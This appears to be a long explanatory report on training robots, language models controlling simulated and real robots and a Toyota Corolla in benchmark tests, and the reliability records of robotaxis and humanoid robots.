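If the stiffness k is 500 newtons per metre and the object stops the jaws 6 mm short of the commanded position, the gripper is pressing with about 3 newtons. A demonstrator who wants a firm grip commands the jaws to close further than they can go, and the recording includes that command. A policy can therefore learn to squeeze without a touch sensor. But friction in the gears makes this force estimate less accurate, and the estimate doesn't show where on the finger the contact is or whether the object has started to slip.

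### Whether more data will be enough

Language models became general by training on enormous amounts of text, and robots have no comparable source of data. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read 10 trillion words, roughly the amount used to train recent large language models. The 10,000 hours of robot data used to train π0 amount to a little over one year. By this crude measure, the language models have about 67,000 times as much data.

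Figure's *Introducing Index* says that generalisation "is a Data Problem", and the company is trying to close the gap with human video. People upload 30 minutes of it every second through Figure's app, or 43,200 hours a day. At this rate, the project collects as many hours as π0's robot data in less than six hours, but it would take about 42 years to match the reading time in the example. Figure says it is on course for a hundred times as much, which would cut the 42 years to about five months.

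These comparisons treat an hour of reading and an hour of video as equivalent, which nobody has established. They also leave open how much data a household robot needs, since it doesn't have to learn everything in a library to load a dishwasher.

#### What a scaling law would show

The main evidence for the optimistic view is that performance improves predictably with data. In language models, error falls along a smooth curve as training data grows, and researchers call such a curve a scaling law. 爱范儿 reports that Figure found a similar pattern when it increased the amount of human video. A simple form of the law is

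E = c × D^(−b)

where E is the error, D the amount of data, and c and b are constants that researchers measure. How useful the law is depends on b. Helix 2.5 failed in 44% of trials. If failures followed this law, cutting them to 1% would take 44 times as much data with b = 1, about 1,900 times as much with b = 0.5, and about 300,000 times as much with b = 0.3. Holson's remark that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data suggests that b is not close to 1.

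A law for one kind of error may also not apply to another. NOWnews describes the pattern Figure found as an improvement in predicting physical movement. A policy could keep improving its average prediction of hand positions and still miss a handle, because a chore often depends on a few moments of contact that contribute little to the average.

The variety of the data seems to matter as well as the amount. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on short new tasks, while the second did well. A robot may therefore learn less from another million videos of people folding towels than from videos of a thousand chores nobody had filmed before.

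#### Learning from people on video

People and robots look and move differently, which makes it hard to train robots on video of people. Physical Intelligence explains that researchers used to address this with special techniques, such as digitally replacing human hands with robot hands in the video. The company instead trained a robot model on human and robot data together. It reports that models start to transfer what they learn from people to robots as they get larger and train on more data. If that continues, some of the difficulty of using human video will disappear without a separate solution.

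However, this doesn't supply the missing forces. Figure's earlier success with video fits this limitation. In *Project Go-Big*, the company reported that its robots could find their way through cluttered spaces after training only on video from people's viewpoint. That task depends almost entirely on sight, while tightening a jar lid also depends on force.

Helix 2.5 is a stronger reply, because beds and towels do involve contact. But it also trained on data from robots doing the three chores, which could have taught it how hard to pull. Human video may teach a robot where to put its hands and in what order to do things, so that developers need much less robot data, only enough to teach it how much force to use. How quickly they could add new chores would then depend on how much robot data each one needed.

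#### Simulation

Simulation has worked well for training balance, and simulators can provide data on every force in a scene, which video cannot. But simulating household scenes takes far more computing. When Larchenko and colleagues ran six BEHAVIOR simulators on one graphics processor, the six combined produced experience only 1.1 times as fast as real time. Evaluating all 100 tasks ten times took about 20 hours on eight machines.

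That evaluation cost about $300, though, or 30 cents an attempt, and the simulator could reset a whole kitchen in about ten seconds, neither of which a real test home can match. Inexact simulation of friction and contact is the more serious weakness, because a robot's hand depends on both. Simulation seems more likely to help with ordering the steps of a chore than with gripping a wet glass.

#### Practice

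Practising on real objects gives a robot data about real contact, including the mistakes that demonstrations lack. π0.7 offers the best evidence that this helps. Its training data included attempts that π*0.6 had made during reinforcement learning. The resulting general model matched specialised versions of π*0.6 at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and it completed more per hour when building boxes and folding varied laundry. When Ai and colleagues left the robots' own attempts out of the training data, the results were worse on all of these tasks.

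Larchenko and colleagues had less success with practice. They restored simulated scenes to the moment just before a failure and recorded ways to recover. For turning on a radio, this raised the success rate from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. For setting up a coffee station, recoveries by human operators raised the score from 0.27 to 0.37, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the benefit disappeared as the main policy trained for longer. Recovery data may help weak policies more than strong ones, or the team may have collected too little of it.

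Practice also requires a person or program to judge each attempt and put everything back. A company can organise this for laundry in its own office, but doing it for thousands of chores would take much more work. A robot that practised with a customer's glasses would also break some of them.

#### Problems that more practice with hands won't solve

To do chores in a home, a robot must remember where things are as well as handle them. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics says current models can be strong over short periods but have limited memory for jobs that take them from room to room. π0.7, for example, receives at most six past images from each camera, taken one second apart, although the part of the system that chooses the next step also keeps a record of earlier steps.

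To address this, Canberk's team gave the policy a 3D map of the home as an extra input and trained it on scans of more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data. Canberk credits the map with making the robot more coherent in unfamiliar homes.

A language model might also take over the remembering and planning. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to direct a small humanoid as it tidied an unfamiliar kitchen. The system used a library of separate skills and no vision-language-action model (VLA). If such systems work well, a robot's own policy will have less to learn, and the relevant data gap will be in individual skills such as grasping and opening drawers.

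### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a graph of success rate against the amount of training data. A developer would train the same policy on, say, five different amounts of data, and outside evaluators would test each version in unfamiliar homes on chores kept secret from the developer. They would count only completed chores as successes. If the failure rate fell steadily as the data increased, the slope would show how much more data a reliable robot needs. A success rate that leveled off at 80% would suggest that the data lacks something.

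A laboratory could test whether that something is touch by building one robot with touch sensors and training two policies on it, one with the touch readings and one without. The test should include chores where the hand hides the object, such as finding a key at the bottom of a bag. The laboratory would then train both policies again with ten times as much human video. If the policy without touch caught up, video and joint readings would be an adequate substitute for touch; otherwise, collecting more video would be the wrong way to close the gap.

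Both experiments could be done with existing technology, but they would require many trials. If each version of a policy were tested 420 times, as Figure did, a graph with five points would take 2,100 trials in real homes. Several institutions could share the work, as in RoboArena, where seven institutions ran more than 600 episodes between them. However, those institutions chose their own locations, and the task was simpler than making a stranger's bed.

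## Language models in control of a robot or a car

A general-purpose language model, such as Claude or GPT, can control a robot or a car without any robot training, but how well it does depends heavily on the control interface. Models mostly fail when they have to command every joint or hand movement, and do much better when they send simple instructions to software that handles walking, grasping or steering.

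The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Berman and colleagues, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They tested twelve models, six of them Anthropic's, so the company has an interest in the results, although the researchers used the same prompts for every model. The newest models they tested were Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones.

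### Four ways to connect a model to a body

Suppose a language model has to get a four-legged robot across a room. It could do this through any of the study's four control interfaces:

- In direct control, the model sets the force at every joint, sees what happened and sets the forces again.
- In programmatic control, the model writes a short program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The program then runs without the model.
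- In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reward function and trains a new policy, which then controls the robot.
- In policy control, the model sends commands such as "forward at half a metre per second" to a walking policy that somebody else trained.

These interfaces require very different amounts of work from the model. If the robot needs five seconds to cross the room and 83 commands a second, direct control takes 415 commands for each of 12 joints, or about 5,000 numbers. Policy control might need three commands. With programmatic control, the model makes no decisions while the robot moves, but its program has to handle every slip and wobble.

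Direct and programmatic control are better evidence of whether a language model could run an unfamiliar body than tests with a ready-made walking policy, which works only for the body it was made for. Direct control could still be called an unfair test, since people don't consciously control each muscle when they walk. Walking policies also exist for most commercial four-legged robots, and anyone who connected a language model to such a robot would probably use them. Berman and colleagues conclude that tests of a model on its own will understate what it can do as part of a robot's software.

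### Controlling joints and hands directly

The researchers paused the simulated legged robots while a model chose its next command, so that slow responses wouldn't affect the results. Models still did badly at controlling the robots directly. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up.

The humanoid was harder, and no model got it to stand up from a collapsed position, whether by direct control, by writing code or by training a policy. Most models had 35 attempts with each interface, so a model with a true success rate of a few percent could still have failed every time.

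A robot arm fixed to a base doesn't have to balance, so direct control is more realistic. In simulated kitchens, the models moved an arm with the seven-number hand commands described at the start. After each movement they received camera images and force readings from the gripper, but not the objects' locations. Each model attempted 40 tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, five times each. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Mythos Preview, completing 11 of 200 attempts. Newer models often made more progress before failing, such as reaching and touching the right object.

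These figures are probably out of date. The newer GPT-6 Astra did much better with a simulated arm in the computer-use experiment described earlier, although pressing keys is a different task from moving plates.

The models controlled the four-legged robot better by writing code. Programs written by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to demonstrate stable balance. A program reacts at full speed no matter how long the model took to write it, so this interface avoids the delay between a model's decisions.

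The models often needed several tries to get a program right. The researchers tested this with simple control tasks, including balancing a pendulum and playing an invented pinball game that could not have been in any model's training data. Most first attempts were poor, and newer Claude models did better mainly because they revised their approach after a failure. A failed first attempt does no harm in a simulator, but a real humanoid would fall over, and a real car might hit something.

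### Telling the model where things are

A movable cursor improved the models' control of the arm more than any extra picture did. The researchers added the cursor, a red cross, to the image from the gripper's camera. A model could place it anywhere in the image to find out which object was there and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50).

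Depth maps, which show distance as colour, and images with every object outlined and labelled made little difference. They contain much of the same information as the cursor, but the model has to extract it from a whole picture. A compass reading helped every model that guided a walking robot, perhaps for the same reason. The models could often recognise what was in front of them but had trouble locating it exactly.

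This makes the main weakness look fairly easy to fix, since a compass is cheap and ordinary software can measure distances. But the cursor result comes from a simulator, which provides the exact distance to every object. A real robot would have to estimate distances with a depth camera, which can be inaccurate on glass and shiny metal.

A visual aid can also mislead a model. In a trial with a real four-legged robot, Berman and colleagues drew a fixed cross at the centre of the forward camera's image. Opus 4.6 saw a small bin to the left of the cross and concluded that the way was clear. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it. An object left of centre in the image can still be in the way, because the robot's body extends to both sides of the camera's centre line.

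### Supervising a trained policy

A language model can also supervise a VLA instead of moving the arm itself. Berman and colleagues tested this with a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposed a seven-number action at each step. The language model could pass the action on, change it or replace it.

On the 40 kitchen tasks, every language model did far better with MolmoAct than without it, but MolmoAct did even better on its own. Mythos Preview was a worse supervisor than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on these tasks, because it more often overrode proposals that would have worked.

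A simple calculation shows why supervising a good policy is difficult. Let s be the VLA's success rate on its own, h the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils, and r the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. The combined success rate is

s × (1 − h) + (1 − s) × r

Suppose the VLA succeeds 90% of the time. A supervisor that spoils 10% of the successes and rescues 40% of the failures lowers the success rate to 85%, even though it is four times as likely to rescue a failure as to spoil a success. If the VLA never succeeds, the same supervisor raises the rate from 0% to 40%.

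The researchers made three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Several language models had some successes on them, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. MolmoAct's proposals were usually wrong on the new tasks, and Opus 4.5 and later Claude models followed them less often than on the earlier tasks, while the older Opus 4 and 4.1 followed them about as often.

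Dividing the work by task may be better than letting a language model edit every step. Larchenko and colleagues did this in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, where they used GPT-6 Astra for some of the tasks that were difficult for their VLA. This keeps the language model from spoiling the VLA's good attempts, but somebody has to know beforehand which tasks the VLA will fail.

### Finding the way

A walking policy keeps the robot upright, so the language model only has to decide where to go. In simulation, the models guided the four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks, including walking to a marked table, getting through a maze and returning to the start from memory. Mythos Preview had the highest combined score, about 54 out of 100. It could complete simple routes but was unreliable when it had to track the robot's position for a long time.

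In one task, the models had to plan an entire route from a map, with no camera and no chance to correct mistakes. Most struggled at first but improved after a few practice runs along an L-shaped corridor. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs. They had learned one sequence of movements rather than a general way of planning.

Models also struggled in real buildings. Berman and colleagues asked them to guide the four-legged robot once around the office corridors using only its camera, and every model failed. Some missed the opening to the next corridor. Others acted as if the robot had turned when it hadn't, or overshot a turn and sent it back the way it had come. In a separate test, Grok 4.1 Fast saw the target table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it.

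The office trials were informal, and the researchers give no count of attempts. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested navigation on a much larger scale in *UrbanGround*. They built a simulated Hong Kong from the government's 3D maps and had twelve language models walk through it. Each model saw the street from a walker's viewpoint and could open a map that showed its position but no route. The model had up to 150 steps per task, and each movement lasted at most two seconds. Human testers completed all 810 tasks within the same limit.

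| Test in the simulated city | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising things nearby | 75% | 94% |
| Saying in which direction something lies | 23% | 58% |
| Walking to a nearby destination | 15% | 81% |
| Walking to a destination several streets away | 0% | 5% |

Each question about direction had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. This is consistent with the Anthropic study, in which the compass helped.

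Accumulated small errors are unlikely to explain the drop from 81% to 5%. If each short walk succeeded 81% of the time independently, a route would need about 14 of them in a row before the success rate fell to 5%, and the long routes covered only a few city blocks. Longer walks required a route around obstacles that the model couldn't yet see, whereas nearby destinations were visible from the start. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 headed straight across a road towards its goal, ran into a barrier in the middle and kept trying to walk forward. More than half of the long walks still ended closer to the destination than they began.

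Ordinary navigation software could supply the missing route, so the long-walk results understate what a delivery robot with a map service could do. But the software wouldn't solve the problem of avoiding pedestrians. When Ju and colleagues added pedestrians, the collision rate was between 76% and 90%, and no model reached its destination in more than 4% of attempts.

Some of these collisions may have happened because each movement lasts two seconds and the model can't react until it ends. In that time, two people walking towards each other at 1.4 metres per second each close a gap of 5.6 metres. Slow responses can't have caused the collisions, because the simulation paused while a model generated a response. A separate program that stops the robot when someone gets close would probably prevent many collisions.

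In another test, each model received a notice that a path on its route was temporarily closed, and the map marked the closed section. The models respected the closure in only 10% to 47% of attempts. A robot that drives would also have to obey diversions and temporary signs.

Newer models weren't always better at walking through the city. On the short walks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 75% of the time and the newer Opus 5 49%, although Opus 5 was better at recognising things and judging directions. Progress on questions about pictures therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will move around.

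### How slow responses limit control

The models in the Anthropic study made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second when they answered without a separate reasoning step. Controlling a legged robot's joints requires 83 a second, roughly 200 to 400 times as many.

Reasoning made the delays longer. At high reasoning settings, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per decision, and sometimes up to three minutes. For most models, the extra reasoning made little difference to the results or made them worse, so a robot could often use the faster setting with little loss in performance. Mythos Preview was an exception in the navigation tasks, where its score rose from about 40 at a low reasoning setting to 54 at the highest.

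A car doesn't fall over between decisions, but it keeps moving. The distance it travels is

distance = speed × time between decisions

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds and 69 metres in 5 seconds. A person could step into the road and the car could hit them before the model received another image. Extra reasoning would increase the distance to at least 200 metres.

A model can respond more slowly when driving a car than when balancing a robot. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 7 metres between decisions if the model answered twice a second. Today's models would need to be 5 to 10 times as fast to answer that often, a far smaller gap than for joint control. Developers could also leave urgent decisions to other software, as robot makers do with balance. Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, and a language model could choose the route and the lane while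 that system braked for people. However, the more of the driving such software does, the less readers can learn about the language model from the result.

### Language models driving a Toyota Corolla

Several earlier projects had put language models in vehicles, but none had let an unmodified general-purpose model do the driving. Some trained a model on driving data, while others used one to adjust or guide conventional driving software. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four models without most of this help. The models controlled a 2022 Toyota Corolla on a course of traffic cones in an empty car park, with a person in the driver's seat ready to brake. Ramabadran told Phonandroid that the aim wasn't to show that connecting ChatGPT to a car is practical.

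The team fitted the car with a comma four, a small computer with cameras that mounts on the windscreen and sends commands over the car's wiring. A model could view the latest images, set the car in motion or stop it. A motion command specified a direction, a steering angle as a percentage of the permitted maximum, a speed of up to 3.5 metres per second (about 13 km/h) and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The car braked when the time ran out. Until then, it kept moving while the model generated its next command, so the longer the model took, the farther the car travelled on the previous command.

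The course was 127 metres long, with one left turn and two right turns, and ended in a parking area marked with blue cones. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation. After a failed attempt, the team asked the model to consider what had gone wrong.

| Model | Progress on each attempt | Median time to choose a motion command | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s | $9.75 |
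| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s | $3.95 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s | $1.05 |

Only GPT-6 Astra finished. It entered the parking area 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. Its official time, measured until the person in the car took back control, was 5 minutes and 22 seconds. The researchers estimate that a human driver would need well under a minute. According to Ramabadran and colleagues' online leaderboard, the successful attempt cost $7.74 for 135 metres, or about $57 a kilometre.

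Astra's average speed was about 0.45 metres per second, less than half walking pace. Its response time limits how much faster it could drive, because the car typically moved about 4 metres between the image Astra had last seen and the moment its next command took effect. To keep that distance at 4 metres at 50 km/h, Astra would have to respond in about 0.3 seconds.

#### What went wrong

In eight of the eleven attempts, the car got no further than the first corner. The models saw the line of cones but misjudged which side of it the lane was on. GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that green cones marked the left edge and red ones the right, although the colours had no meaning. Slow responses did not cause this mistake.

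Delay did contribute to other failures. Grok's second attempt ended after it sent a command based on an image 17 seconds old. The car had rolled 7.4 metres since the image was taken. Fable's commands often ran out before it sent new ones, which left the car standing. During its second attempt, the car was moving only 15% of the time. Stopping made the turns harder, because the added electronics couldn't turn the wheel until the car was rolling. From a standstill, the wheel took about 4 seconds to get most of the way to a new angle, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

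The car and the instructions also caused some of the difficulty. With the added electronics, the Corolla's tightest turn in typical conditions had a radius of about 16 metres. The instructions gave 60 seconds for a right-angled turn at full steering and 1 metre per second, but at that radius it takes about 25. Speed control was also imperfect. In one attempt, Sol commanded 1 metre per second from a standstill, and the car reached 2.8.

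#### Learning between attempts

Astra improved by driving more carefully. On its first attempt, it sped up before the car had lined up for a right turn, then steered too late. Afterwards it proposed shorter moves at lower speeds. It then kept to between 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second and looked at the road 33 times, up from 13.

Grok and Sol described their mistakes accurately but failed to change how they drove. Grok's plan was to send each new command before the last one ran out, yet in its third attempt every command still came too late. Sol's plan was to ignore the colours of the cones, but it then drove to almost the same spot. Ramabadran and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, which other researchers had already observed when language models played games.

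Each model had only one series of attempts, so luck could account for much of the ranking. The scores also depend on how far the car was allowed to stray. The team counted progress while the car was within 4 metres of the middle of the course. With a limit of 3 metres, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%. Only the two GPT models ran in the same agent software, so software differences could also have affected the models' speed and decisions.

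#### How the interface changed

The team tried several interfaces before the final test. In the first versions, a model drew a path for the car, either as points in metres or as positions in the image, and software followed it. In one development run the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, so the software rejected a turn that had been valid when planning began. The models were also poor at estimating distances in metres.

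The final interface reports steering on the same percentage scale the model uses for commands. A model can command 60%, read that the wheel has reached only 20%, and infer how the car responds without data on its geometry. Ramabadran and colleagues didn't compare the interfaces in controlled trials, so their explanation of what helped is a judgement from experience, but it agrees with the result from the robot arm, where a direct answer about distance helped more than another picture.

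#### What a robot driver would add

DrivingBench tests only part of the judgement needed to drive, and doesn't require the model to control limbs. The test had no other cars, pedestrians, traffic lights or road signs. The model didn't have to find the controls, and the car's electronics reported its speed and steering, so the model didn't have to read the speedometer. A person in the driver's seat had to press a button to set the car moving, and ended all ten failed attempts by braking.

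A robot in the driver's seat would have to do the physical work that the electronics did. Steering would be harder than working the pedals. Musashi's pedal software converts a target speed into ankle movements, and the models in DrivingBench provided target speeds. But Musashi needed 70 seconds to turn a steering wheel by 180 degrees. At the slowest speed Astra requested, the car would travel 35 metres in that time, which is further than the 27 metres between the last two turns.

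## Reliability without a person standing by

Most of the robots and cars described so far had a person nearby who could stop them, put things back or take over. A robot working alone has to avoid failures or deal with them itself, and a successful demonstration is poor evidence that it can.

Demonstrations are too short to show that a robot rarely fails. If a robot completes 20 attempts out of 20, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, because a robot that fails that often has about a 5% chance of completing all 20. In general, after n independent attempts without a failure, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

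### How errors add up

If an errand has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole errand succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

For an errand of 40 steps, small differences in p matter a great deal:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the errand | Failed errands in a year, at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 318 |
| 99% | 67% | 121 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 14 |
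| 99.99% | 99.6% | 1 or 2 |

An owner might accept 14 failures a year if the robot left a towel on the floor each time, but probably not if it left the front door open.

Robots can also repair their mistakes. If a step goes wrong with probability f, and the robot notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

P = (1 − f × (1 − r))ⁿ

If each step fails 1% of the time and the robot repairs 90% of its errors, the errand succeeds 96% of the time. Repairing nine errors out of ten helps as much as cutting the failure rate of every step to a tenth, and it may be easier, because the robot can retry a grasp without needing a better hand.

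To recover from an error, the robot has to notice it and then undo it. To recover from 90% of errors, it needs to notice about 95% of them and undo about 95% of those it notices. Some errors are hard to notice, such as entering the wrong registration number in a parking app that accepts it. Others are obvious but can't be undone, such as breaking a glass. Checking for errors also produces false alarms. If the robot wrongly stops to ask for help after 1% of its successful steps, about a third of otherwise perfect 40-step errands will include a needless stop.

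### Why failures cluster

Real failures often share a cause, such as a dim hallway or an unusual door handle. Suppose a robot makes no errors in nine homes out of ten and fails at 10% of steps in the tenth, so that it averages 99% per step. It then completes 90% of 40-step errands on average, well above the 67% in the table, but less than 2% of them in the tenth home.

Shared causes also make second attempts less useful. A robot that succeeds at 90% of grasps would reach 99% with one retry if the attempts were independent. But if half of its failures have a cause that persists, such as a camera that misjudges the distance to clear glass, one retry raises the rate only to 94.5%. A faulty software update could make thousands of robots in a fleet fail in the same way at once.

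Clustering reduces the value of test results as well. If a developer runs m trials in each home, n trials in total provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same home. Figure ran 14 trials in each home when it tested Helix 2.5. If ρ were only 0.1, its 420 trials would be worth about 183 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 56% success rate would grow from about 5 percentage points to 7. Adding homes would therefore do more for the accuracy of the result than adding trials in the same homes.

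### Why driving needs a stricter standard

A 99.9% success rate sounds good for an errand but would be terrible for driving. A robot that injured someone on one in every 1,000 five-mile drives would cause an injury every 5,000 miles on average. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where its robotaxis operate have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so the robot's rate would be about 53 times as high.

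Deaths are much rarer, which makes them hard to measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If p is that rate per mile, a car that is exactly this dangerous has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of covering n miles without a death. Setting this chance to 5% gives

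n ≈ 3 / p ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and three would raise it to about 711 million.

Less serious crashes are more common, so researchers can measure them sooner. The first three rates below are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the areas where it operates, and the last is the national rate from the RAND study.

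| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

One robot driving without a break at 25 miles an hour would take about 65 years to cover 14 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Developers can add evidence from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A robot driver would be harder to simulate, because the simulator would also have to reproduce physical mistakes such as a foot slipping off a pedal.

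### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with no human driver. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below its benchmark for human drivers. Its rate of crashes that cause serious injury or death is 0.01 per million miles, 95% below the benchmark, and its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is 93% below.

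The comparison depends on which human drivers and which crashes Waymo counts. For its own cars, the company uses the crash reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same counties, excluding freeway crashes, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault for both groups. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this last adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so it makes little difference to the conclusion.

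Researchers outside the company have found a similar pattern. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024, when its cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's cars had crashes of this kind 68% less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city, which range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study's method is independent, but its mileage data and crash reports come from Waymo.

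Critics raise several objections to such comparisons:

- Waymo's cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.
- Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down 82%.
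- The cars operate mostly in mild weather, and companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents, according to experts and sceptics in the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).
- Waymo combines results from many versions of its software, so the average may not describe the newest one.

The first two objections limit what the record covers, but they are unlikely to explain an 82% reduction. Heavy underreporting could explain it, although serious crashes are hard to hide when police and other drivers are present.

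The record on deaths is still inconclusive. The L.A. Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars and says the company didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. They still count in a comparison with human drivers, because the human rate also includes deaths the driver didn't cause. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

Stopping is not always safe either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes were mostly excessive caution. In one case, a car that wasn't qualified for freeways turned onto one by mistake and stopped in a lane. A driver going around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's crash rates don't include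 this kind of harm because its comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, as police data do for human drivers. A humanoid driver that froze whenever it was confused would create the same danger.

### Tesla's record

Tesla's record is much shorter, and its early service had safety monitors in the cars. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the period from the launch in June 2025. Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. That would be about four times the minor-collision rate Tesla gives for human drivers of its cars, or eight times a national rate based on NHTSA's figures.

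These ratios are probably too high, because robotaxi companies have to report many small bumps that a human driver would ignore. IIHS judged only 22% of 736 reported robotaxi crashes serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would be that serious, which would put its rate at roughly twice the national one. But the regulator narrowed its reporting rules in 2025, so the share may be higher for Tesla. The monitors must also have prevented some crashes, but Electrek points out that no data exists on how many.

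Tesla now also runs cars without monitors. In July 2026 the company claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This distance is too short to show anything about injuries, since even with no injury crashes Tesla would need 0.8 million miles to beat Waymo's human benchmark. By mid-October Tesla claimed 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Human drivers would be expected to have about ten injury crashes over that distance, at the rate Waymo calculates for Austin.

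The new figure is therefore meaningful, but it comes from the company and excludes miles with monitors. Tesla also restricts these rides to slow streets and car parks. The median speed just before a crash in its 43 robotaxi reports was 1 mile an hour, and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. The record suggests that the cars rarely hurt anyone at low speed. It doesn't show how safe they would be on faster roads, and 3.11 million miles is well short of the 14 million needed to assess serious injuries.

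A robot driver might have to be as safe as Waymo rather than the average person, because a city that already has safer robotaxis has little reason to accept a more dangerous driver. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and a robot would have to drive about 4.5 million miles without one to show that its rate was lower. Robots have so far driven at walking pace on a campus, so nobody can yet calculate a useful crash rate for them.

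### Humanoids and home robots at work

NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers vehicles, so the makers of humanoids and home robots can largely choose what to disclose about failures. Their figures tend to come from short trials. Humanoid (2026), a British robot maker, tested a two-armed wheeled robot at a Ford centre in Cologne, where it carried 8 kg containers between workstations. The company claims an hour of uninterrupted operation, 83 picks an hour and "near-perfect 97% reliability".

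At that pace, a 3% failure rate means about 2.5 failed picks an hour, or 20 in an eight-hour shift. The announcement leaves out how many picks the percentage is based on and whether a person or a robot dealt with the failures. The rule of three also applies to time. If interruptions occur at random, an hour without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that they are more than 20 minutes apart on average. To show that they are at least 40 hours apart on average, a full working week, the robot would have to run for 120 hours without one.

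An hour-long demonstration also shows almost nothing about wear. A robot making 83 picks an hour for eight hours a day would make about 166,000 in a year of 250 working days. A cable or gear that wore out after 20,000 picks would last through the demonstration but fail within about six weeks. Charging reduces working time further. A robot that ran for two hours and then charged for one would be available two-thirds of the time, so an employer would need three robots to fill two positions around the clock.

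Independent assessments are more cautious than the makers' announcements. The *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, rates robots on mobility, manipulation, cognition and safety, from 0 (ability absent) to 4 (highly autonomous, at least comparable to a human), but it does not measure how long a robot can sustain its performance. The institute tried the scale on Unitree's G1, the model used in TNG's go-kart, and found that the robot had made considerable progress in mobility but needed significant further development before it could fully meet industrial requirements.

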